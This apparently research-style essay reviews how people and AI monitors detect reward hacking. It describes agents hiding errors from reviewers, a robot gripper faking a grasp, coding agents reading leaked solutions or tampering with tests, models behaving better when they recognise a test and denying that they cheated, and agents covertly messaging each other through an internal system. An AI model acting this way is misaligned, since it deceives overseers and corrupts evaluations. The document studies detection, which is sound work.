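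Reviewers can check their beliefs about an environment by writing down the highest return they think any agent could earn, then training an agent to see whether it earns more. In the invented StarCraft example, a reviewer who believed that shields never recover would have written 350. An agent that earned 500 would have proved that belief wrong before anyone watched a battle. Feldt's suspicion of the aircraft scores and the surprise at the tenfold better jumps came from informal versions of this comparison. The check fails when an exploit earns no more than succeeding as intended would. It would not have exposed the StarCraft agents that handed their units to the game's own AI, because the researchers expected their agents to win.

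## Partial views and results that look legitimate

A reviewer can spot a reward error from an agent's behaviour only if they see the relevant part and can tell it from good behaviour. Spotting the error therefore also depends on how much of the behaviour the reviewer can see and how legitimate bad results look. Neither property depends directly on how long the task is, how many situations it contains or how rare the bad ones are.

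A reviewer has a *partial view* when the record leaves out evidence about whether the result is good. A bad result *resembles* a good one when the record contains evidence that distinguishes them, but the reviewer would not notice the difference in the time available.

Partial views and results that look legitimate can each occur without the other. For example, if a camera covers only half of the CoastRunners course, a boat that is on fire and going the wrong way still looks like a failure.

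Dharna and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which anyone checking the output could see all of it and still find nothing unusual. CycleGAN, a program, learned to turn aerial photos into maps and the maps back into photos. Its score depended partly on how closely the final photo matched the original. An ordinary map doesn't show that much detail, so the program encoded the detail in a faint pattern that people can't see. In one example, it recovered the black dots on a white roof using a patch of map that looked plain grey.

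| | Bad result looks bad | Bad result looks good |
|---|---|---|
| **Full view** | Circling boat, whole course on video | Map with an invisible pattern |
| **Partial view** | Burning boat, half the course on video | Robot claw in front of a ball |

Reviewers also cannot see a harm that occurs after the review ends. They can sometimes discover it by waiting, which would not help them see what is behind a claw.

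### The claw and the camera

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents without writing a reward function. A person repeatedly picked the better of two short clips, and the agent trained on a reward function inferred from those choices. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

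OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that another robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to have a grip. According to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of similar cases, the object was a ball, the hand never touched it, and the human reviewers approved. Their approval trained the reward function to favour the trick, so the robot could learn it without knowing that anyone was watching.

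The trick worked because a single camera records direction but not distance. In a simple model of a camera, a point that is x to the side, y up and z away from the lens appears in the image at:

$$\left(\frac{x}{z}, \frac{y}{z}\right)$$

A claw 1 metre away and 10 centimetres to the side appears in the same place in the image as a ball 2 metres away and 20 centimetres to the side, if both are level with the lens. The viewer has to judge depth from other cues, such as size and shadow.

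OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. More comparisons from the original view would probably have reinforced the error, because people would have kept choosing the clips where the claw covered the ball. The simulator also had to track the positions of the claw and the ball, so software could have detected whether the two touched and shown reviewers the result.

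People can sometimes judge robots accurately from video. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), five robotics engineers watched 60 full videos of simulated robots and decided whether each had completed its task. Their answers matched the benchmark's in 59 cases. But the robots had not learned from these engineers' approval, so nothing had pushed them towards behaviour that would fool the engineers.

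### A failure that leaves no trace

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what agents learn when people judge them from partial observations. Let s be what really happened in a run and O(s) what the reviewer saw of it. Several different runs may look the same, so the reviewer holds a belief B about which of them took place and judges the run by its expected return:

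$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}[G(s')]$$

G is the true return and G_obs is the return as it looks to the reviewer. Standard training on the reviewer's comparisons leads the agent to maximise G_obs. Lang and colleagues define two errors for each run:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

E⁺ is how far the reviewer overestimates the run, and E⁻ is how far they underestimate it. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to the reviewer and has a higher average E⁺. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average E⁻ but also a lower true return, because it gives up something useful to make a good impression. Neither term implies intent by the agent.

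Lang and colleagues prove that if a given run always looks the same to the reviewer, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show at least one of these failures. The comparison is with an optimal policy that doesn't look optimal.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the reviewer sees only a log. The agent has installed a graphics driver and can now stop, try to install a second package, or try to install it with error messages switched off. If the second installation succeeds, the log shows it whether error messages are on or off. If it fails with error messages off, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after the driver.

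The true return is 11 if both installations succeed, 1 if the agent stops after installing the driver, −4 if the second installation fails openly and −5 if it fails silently. Suppose the second installation works half the time, and a reviewer who sees no mention of it in the log thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent hid a failure. The reviewer's expected return for such a log is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

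| After installing the driver, the agent | True average return | Average return as it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the second package, errors shown | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second package, errors hidden | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Hiding errors looks best to the reviewer, although showing them is better, so training would select the policy that hides them. The reviewer is already fairly suspicious, but training would favour showing errors only if the reviewer believed that more than five in six silent logs conceal a failure.

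A reviewer who is too suspicious causes a different problem, called overjustification. If the second installation works only one time in ten, the agent should stop. But a reviewer who is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure will value stopping at −4.4, while an open attempt earns an average of −2.5. The agent then learns to attempt an installation that usually fails, just to put the failure on record.

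Lang and colleagues also tested a version of training that used an exact model of a simulated reviewer's beliefs. It found the best policy in three of four cases where standard training did not, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the case worked out above, the resulting agent still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so comparing logs can't reveal which behavior the reviewer would prefer. If reviewers could see the agent's commands as well as the log, they would be able to tell that it had switched the messages off.

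### Raters with three to ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning on a reward meant to stand in for human approval. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

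The researchers used two rewards for the reading task. One came from a model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from a model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

The study's "false positive rate" is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, so it counts missed errors rather than false alarms.

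| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The rises of 24.1 and 18.3 in the study's summary are therefore percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60 percent more wrong answers in each of those two cases. Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases.

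Raters missed errors for different reasons in the two tasks. They had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read, so they had only a partial view even though the whole passage was on screen. In the programming task, they could see the whole program, but their own tests were often too easy to expose its faults. One program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. Programs written after training were also harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first.

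Raters spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so less effort doesn't explain the result. Models rewarded for correctness itself misled people much less.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The models that supplied the reward never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

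When the critics repaired the setup for the reading task with the general reward and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the newer model and restored the cuts, accuracy stayed near chance, but training no longer raised reward while lowering accuracy. They did not repeat the human part of the study.

In a reply published with another version of the critique, the original researchers said that such cuts are common in training software. They had withheld the passage from the reward models to imitate people who have no time to check long sources.

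The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It doesn't change how many wrong answers the raters accepted, so the study remains useful evidence that people can miss errors even when the relevant material is on screen.

The critics also found a reward error that the original team had apparently overlooked. When they repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. Someone reading a single answer would see a plausible argument for A or B, but a tally of 30 answers would make the pattern obvious.

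In the 2025 shopping experiment, customers who couldn't see the products' features rated a misleading chatbot as highly as a better one until they learned the outcome. The 2026 robot study found that engineers can judge completed tasks well when the video shows what they need. Neither study repeated the earlier test or measured how much a partial view or a close resemblance lowers a reviewer's hit rate.

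### Where the evidence is in coding tasks

Coding agents leave text records, and a reviewer may see the finished code, the agent's actions, its explanations or all three. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) asked three software engineers to review complete records from TRACE, a benchmark of simulated sessions between a user and a coding agent, written by an AI model. The final set has 517 sessions, averaging about 26 messages each, and 268 of the sessions contain a reward hack.

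The engineers rated how hard it was to find the hack, or to confirm there was none, on a scale based mainly on time. A rating of 1 meant less than five minutes, 2 a few minutes, 3 about 15 minutes, 4 at least half an hour, and 5 more than an hour or that they needed expertise or information they didn't have. The average was 2.5, so a typical hack in TRACE seems to take minutes to find, whereas the circling boat took seconds.

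This rating probably underestimates the difficulty of finding hacks in general. The researchers instructed the model to write hacks that careful analysis could detect, and human reviewers removed about 19 percent of the sessions, so hacks that leave no evidence in the record were unlikely to get into the benchmark.

AI reviewers had more trouble with TRACE. The best, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged each session alone and 63 percent when it could compare several. These scores combine hits and false alarms, so they are not hit rates. Models were better at identifying hacks that tampered with tests than hacks that followed a request literally but missed its purpose. Deshpande and colleagues report that people did well on both. Models also tended to approve a hack when the user in the session had accepted the work. The user's acceptance made a bad result look legitimate without changing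 the code.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested how much an AI monitor relies on an agent's explanations. They told agents to look for ways to pass tests without solving the task as intended, and collected 3,632 successful hacks. GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious each record looked. The hit rates below are for a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

| What the record of the hack contained | AI monitor's hit rate |
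|---|---|
| Actions, results and the agent's original reasoning | 82% |
| Actions, results and reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 62% |
| Actions and results only | 44% |

In the bell-curve model of detection, the fall from 82 to 44 percent corresponds to a drop in d′ from about 2.6 to 1.5, so the monitor became worse at telling hacks from honest work, not just more reluctant to flag them. However, the average suspicion score for honest runs was the same in all three comparisons, which suggests the researchers left those records unchanged. Removing the explanations from the honest runs too might have given a different result.

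Even the shortest version included every command and its result, but not what the agent had said about its purpose. Rewriting the reasoning made the most difference for hacks closest to legitimate work, such as a trivially simple method that happened to pass.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even a correct result conceals a hack. An agent had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. In one run, it built a program that matched the records using the supplied data. In another, it found the hidden answers online and converted them to the required format. Both runs earned full reward. The final file shows the groupings but not how the agent produced them, so a reviewer would need the run history to tell the two runs apart.

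A transcript of the agent's actions can still leave out which files the agent had access to, how the system prepared the agent's work for scoring, and where the reward came from. Zheng and colleagues tested whether software could distinguish runs in which an agent used a loophole from runs in which the loophole was merely available. A detector that used only transcripts was right 36 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for their system, which also recorded events on the host computer.

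That gap may partly reflect other differences between the two detectors. BenchShield can return four verdicts, including "inconclusive", so 36 percent accuracy is not necessarily worse than guessing. People supplied the reference labels, but the accuracy figures are for software and don't show how well people would do with transcripts alone.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, likewise found that the cases AI reviewers missed were concentrated in tasks where the final product did not show whether the agent had used an exploit or ordinary modelling.

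### What length and size may be getting blamed for

Some of the difficulty that people attribute to long horizons may arise because reviewers see only part of the behavior or because the results look legitimate. The model that secretly passed along applicants' nationality in its loan summaries needed only two steps, but each summary looked honest. In the coin-flip task, a reviewer could read any single attempt in full and find nothing wrong.

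A long record can also leave a reviewer with a partial view. A reviewer with an hour would have to skip most of a book-length record like those in *SWE-Marathon*. If the exploit is on a page they skipped, a tool that directs them to that page could solve the problem without shortening the task.

The overlap with large state spaces is smaller. Even a complete view of each reviewed run doesn't show what happens in situations nobody reviewed. But bad behaviour that looks legitimate can make a review seem more thorough than it was. A reviewer who watches a car drive in the rain and doesn't recognise its braking as dangerous will still count rain as covered.

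Long horizons can probably also cause mistakes on their own. They seem to have done so in Hungry Thirsty, where the experts knew the whole task and a failing agent was easy to recognise.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people records of coding runs that vary in three ways:

- **Length:** 20 steps or 200.
- **View:** the log alone, or the log and the agent's commands.
- **Appearance:** a bad result that visibly breaks something, or one that looks like success.

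This gives eight combinations. Every group should have enough time to read the whole record and the same share of bad runs, because people miss more bad cases when they are rare. The researchers would count false alarms as well as hits. If longer records lowered the hit rate even when reviewers saw everything and the bad result looked bad, length by itself would make bad runs harder to spot. If length mattered only when reviewers saw the log alone or the bad result looked like success, length would be making those problems worse. If it mattered only after the researchers imposed a time limit, the likely cause would be that reviewers didn't have time to read the whole record.

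No published study seems to have made this comparison with people. Each group would need to judge about 90 bad runs for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in hit rate from 70 to 50 percent between any two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level. All eight groups together would need to make about 720 judgments of bad runs, plus enough judgments of sound runs to measure false alarms.

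## What collections of known cases can show about undetected ones

Without such an experiment, most people learn what reward errors look like from collections of known cases. Dharna and colleagues present 26 accounts from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, told firsthand by the scientists involved, and the other ten come from interviews, papers and other public sources. The team mostly left out staged tests of whether a model would manipulate or blackmail someone, preferring behaviour that surprised researchers who were working on something else.

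Their work continues the collection by Lehman and colleagues (final version 2020), which gathered stories that researchers in digital evolution had mostly shared informally. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind also keeps a well-known list of examples of "specification gaming", which is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but not its purpose. The three searches were not independent, because Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both collections of anecdotes and Krakovna co-authored the newer one.

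*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a much larger collection. It contains 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Nobody has verified the reports. A language model sorted them into 14 categories, and the public version includes only those labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. The model labelled 217 of the 3,607 reports, or 6 percent, as reward hacking.

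### The selection argument

It is tempting to read such a collection as a survey. If few of the recorded cases involve delayed effects, for example, delay might seem to be a minor problem. The argument against this reading runs as follows:

1. A case enters a collection only if someone noticed it.
2. Whether someone notices a case depends on properties such as delay or a partial view.
3. Therefore, the share of recorded cases with a property does not show how well that property hides errors.

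Someone nearly always has to notice a case and find it worth telling before it enters a collection. An agent that drives in circles makes a better story than a crash penalty that is too small, so collections of anecdotes probably under-represent dull errors even when people have found them. In a collection of unverified reports, some entries may not be errors, because a frustrated user can mistake incompetence for cheating.

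Software can find some flaws before anyone notices an exploit. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to look for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks. But Wang and colleagues derived BenchJack's list of eight common flaws from past incidents, so even this search starts from what people had already noticed.

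Readers hope the collection will show whether a given property affects how often people notice misspecified rewards. The evidence for such an effect is fairly good for rare events and partial views, and weaker for long horizons and large state spaces. The argument holds whether or not a property has this effect. If it had none, its share of the noticed cases would roughly match its share of all cases, but nobody could tell that from the collection.

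The reason is that each share mixes two unknown quantities. Let π be the share of all reward errors that have the property, h₁ the chance that people find an error with it, and h₀ the chance that they find one without it. The property's share of the collection is then:

$$s = \frac{\pi h_1}{\pi h_1 + (1-\pi) h_0}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 reward errors, and 400 of them have delayed effects. People find 30 percent of the errors with delayed effects and 60 percent of the rest. A collection of the errors they found contains 120 with delayed effects and 360 without, so a quarter of the recorded cases involve delay. Of the 520 errors that nobody found, 280 involve delay, which is more than half.

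A reader who sees only the collection can't distinguish this situation from two very different ones:

| Share of all errors with the property | Effect of the property on detection | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Halves it | 25% |
| 25% | None | 25% |
| 14% | Doubles it | 25% |

The user reports may show the same distortion. They include 622 reports of destructive actions, almost three times as many as of reward hacking. Agents may destroy things more often than they exploit their rewards, but the gap could also arise because users would almost certainly notice missing files and may not realize that an agent faked a passing test.

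How hard people look also affects how much they find. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 AI models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, under three prompts, and audited all 1,518 records individually. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1 percent of successful runs involved cheating. A US government audit had earlier found cheating in 0.3 percent of Cybench logs, and another study had found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Closer reading explains only part of the difference, because the government's figure also counts failed runs and the audits covered different sets of models.

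In principle, two independent searches can give an estimate of how many errors both have missed. If one review finds n₁ errors, another finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two reviews find 30 and 20 errors, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 50. The reviews have found 38 of these, so about 12 remain undetected. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. Collections of anecdotes don't allow this calculation because their authors know each other's cases. Even with separate reviewers, the estimate would probably be too low, since people tend to miss the same errors, as Panko's spreadsheet groups did.

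### What a known case can prove

One well-documented case can prove that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a model with a reward meant to produce a "nerdy" personality, which happened to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of the resulting answers to train new models. A quirk in one reward can therefore spread to other models through their training data, and a reviewer who examined only the newest model's reward might find nothing wrong with it.

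Collections can also record how each error was found, which gives reviewers ideas about where to look. The StarCraft researchers found theirs by watching their agents play, and the designer of the aircraft experiment distrusted a score that improved too fast. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for managing software for more than two months in 2026, at first to pass messages to each other and later with administrator control. OpenAI learned of it only when the activity crashed a system in early July. The weakness was in the environment, but training continued throughout and reinforced the search for exploits.

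That case also has a *discovery lag*, the time between the start of a problem and its discovery. Lags are useful because they show how long problems went unnoticed under real conditions. But the lags in a collection are too short on average, because the slowest discoveries haven't happened yet. Suppose half of all errors each take one month to find and the other half each take 24 months. Someone who compiles the known cases a year after the errors were made will see only the quick discoveries and report an average lag of one month, although the true average is 12.5 months.

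### Benchmarks that people had already checked

Benchmarks for coding agents provide better dates, because the people who check the tasks and those who later find flaws in them usually publish their results. Human annotators validated the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI in 2024. About a year later, in 2025, users of the benchmark discovered that the history stored in its code repositories exposed solutions. In 2026, about two years after the validation, an OpenAI audit found flawed tests among the tasks.

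Different properties probably explain the two misses. Someone who checks whether a task is clear and its tests are fair has little reason to open the repository's history, so the annotators may have seen only part of what an agent could reach. They could see the tests, but a flawed test can look reasonable until somebody submits a solution that its author never imagined, and a programming problem has a very large range of possible solutions. Both explanations are inferences from the kind of flaw, since nobody tested what the annotators would have noticed under other conditions.

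A flaw can also stay hidden because agents don't yet use it. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 runs in which agents passed tasks from five benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent did not show the ability the task was meant to test. They count it as reward hacking only if the record also contains evidence of a specific exploit, the agent's intent, and an effect or intended effect on the grade.

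The table gives their results on SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks. It includes only tasks that all the compared models from the same company had passed, except that the newest models passed somewhat fewer.

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with confirmed reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
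| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 |

GPT-5.1 hacked two of the benchmark's 104 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol hacked 71, most commonly again by looking up the solution in the repository's history. A reviewer who had read only GPT-5.1's runs might reasonably have called the benchmark sound. The delay in discovering a flaw therefore includes both the time until an agent uses it and the time from then until a person notices. Only the second period measures how hard the exploit was to spot.

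Language models judged the runs, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 39 by hand. The researchers agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 cases, but people often agree by chance when most cases are of one kind. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.25. One was consistently harsher, which is consistent with the two having different thresholds. The language models matched the human verdict in all 31 cases where the researchers agreed on the full three-way label, but those were presumably the clearer cases.

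Fixing a known flaw can conceal a related one. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the command that an agent had used to read a withheld test from the repository's history. The old exploit failed when they replayed it, so the repair looked complete. But the environment still contained another copy of the test, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. A list of known exploits can help a reviewer confirm that those exploits no longer work, but it may not reveal others.

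### Falling rates of visible cheating

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seldom cheat. Their source was the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI evaluation company Gray Swan. The tracker's reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6 percent.

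Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Gray Swan repeated each scenario five times. A score of 0.8 percent therefore means cheating in one run out of 125, which would be compatible with a true rate of almost 4 percent even if the runs were independent. The tracker compares models at one point in time, but results for successive models suggest a trend. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

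The fall in the SWE-bench Pro table is even steeper, from 73 to 11 percent. About 7 points of it arise because Luo and colleagues examined only passes, so when a model stops cheating on a task and fails it instead, the task disappears from the count. They also didn't ensure that every model had equal access to the repository history and the internet, so they don't attribute the fall to better alignment.

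Earlier evidence pointed in several directions. Rogero reviewed studies of whether more capable models hack their rewards more often and called the results mixed.

Honest agents are good for their users, but they remove one of the main ways people discover reward errors, so a fall in cheating doesn't mean that the rewards have improved.

### Fewer errors or fewer noticed ones

The recorded rate of cheating is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of cases that observers catch. Suppose the recorded rate falls from 8 percent to 2 percent. If observers caught 80 percent of cases throughout, true cheating fell from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. But if true cheating stayed at 10 percent, the share they caught fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

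Training can cause the second kind of fall. Developers sometimes use a monitor to detect reward hacks and penalise them. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Their method confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a set of parameters, then removes those parameters after training. It also prevented some undetected hacks, though only in small models with simple monitors.

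Instructions can change the form of cheating as well as its amount. Kouremetis found that the strictest warnings cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent on average, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. An auditor who checked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when a line in the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Anthropic should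 measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported signs of such awareness in 43 percent of its audit records for the related model Mythos 5.2, but said little about how it changed the model's behaviour.

The same experiment nearly produced a missed detection. Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely across a wider set of environments that peralice, skimming the runs that an automated grader had flagged, at first thought the flags were bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had said its solutions used different numbers from the ones in its code. Asking the model whether it cheated can't replace such checks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

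Some apparent cheating disappears when the task is worded more clearly. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess as a test of "your ability", and the model secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. After Hoang specified that "your ability" meant the model's own reasoning, it used a chess program in none of five games. A fall in recorded cheating could therefore come from better-worded tests.

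Evaluators could separate these explanations by mixing records of known hacks in with the real records each month and measuring what share their reviewers catch. If that share holds steady while recorded cheating falls, the decline is probably real, at least for hacks like the planted ones. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs in full would help catch other kinds.

Another approach is to detect cheating without relying on judgment. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into tasks so that software can detect with certainty when an agent uses one. To compare models fairly, evaluators would have to give old and new ones the same access and instructions. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that evaluators who can't share their transcripts could still publish how they reviewed them for cheating. Readers could then at least see whether the review method changed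 between one year's figure and the next.

### Planting errors on purpose

Collections and trends can't isolate the effect of one task property, but an experiment could if researchers planted the reward errors and changed one property at a time. Suppose reviewers judge rewards for a simulated delivery robot, with 20 minutes, the full rule and the records of 20 runs for each reward. Half of the rewards are sound. The standard version of the task is easy in every respect, and each of the other six versions makes one thing harder.

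| Property | Standard version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 20 decisions per run | 200 decisions per run, in a record of the same length |
| Large state space | Two features of the building vary | Ten features vary |
| Rare event | Bad behaviour in half of the runs | Bad behaviour in one run out of 50 |
| Delayed consequence | Reports of damage arrive at once | Reports arrive after the record ends |
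| Unfamiliar dynamics | Reviewers know that the ramps are slippery | Reviewers think that the ramps are dry |
| Partial view | Cameras cover the whole route | Cameras cover half of it |

Every version would contain the same errors, including both missing terms and wrong weights, so that the effect of an unusually subtle error is not mistaken for the effect of a task property. Reviewers would have to say what was wrong, and flagging an error for the wrong reason would not count as detecting it. The robot should follow scripted behaviour, at least at first, because a trained agent might exploit the same error more blatantly in one version than in another.

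Including the sound rewards lets researchers tell lower sensitivity from a stricter threshold for flagging errors. Suppose reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors in the standard version and wrongly flag 10 percent of the sound rewards, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. In a harder version, they catch only 50 percent of the errors. If they still wrongly flag 10 percent of the sound rewards, d′ has fallen to about 1.3, and better records might help. If they wrongly flag only 3 percent, d′ is nearly unchanged at about 1.9. The main change is then a stricter threshold, and telling reviewers to flag more cases might help.

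The researchers would need about 140 judgments of faulty rewards per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 50 percent in any one version, using a stricter significance level to allow for six comparisons. That makes 980 judgments of faulty rewards in all, and they would need the same number for sound rewards. If each person judged eight rewards, 245 reviewers would spend about 650 hours in total. In practice the researchers would need more judgments, because those made by the same person are not independent.

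The closest existing studies each have some of these features. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* planted known biases in an AI judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and tested whether an AI agent could tell from training logs when a model began to exploit them. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the rewarded habit already correlated with good answers, and such habits may also be harder for people to recognise as errors. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varied the number of linked tasks an agent had to complete, as a stand-in for horizon, but measured how often 13 models took shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several automated detectors with human review and found that an AI judge worked very well in unambiguous cases.

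| Study | Researchers supplied the flaw | Varied a task property | Who looked for the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking* | Yes | Type of bias | AI agent |
| Thaman | Yes | Length of task chain | Nobody; it measured how often models cheat |
| Gabor and colleagues | Yes | No | Software, checked against people |
| Efroni | Yes | No | Software |
| Panko's 1999 spreadsheet experiment | Yes | No | People, but not for reward errors |

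As with spreadsheets, planted errors may be unrepresentative, so the researchers should also include rewards that people got wrong by accident. Booth and colleagues' gridworld study has already produced about 16.
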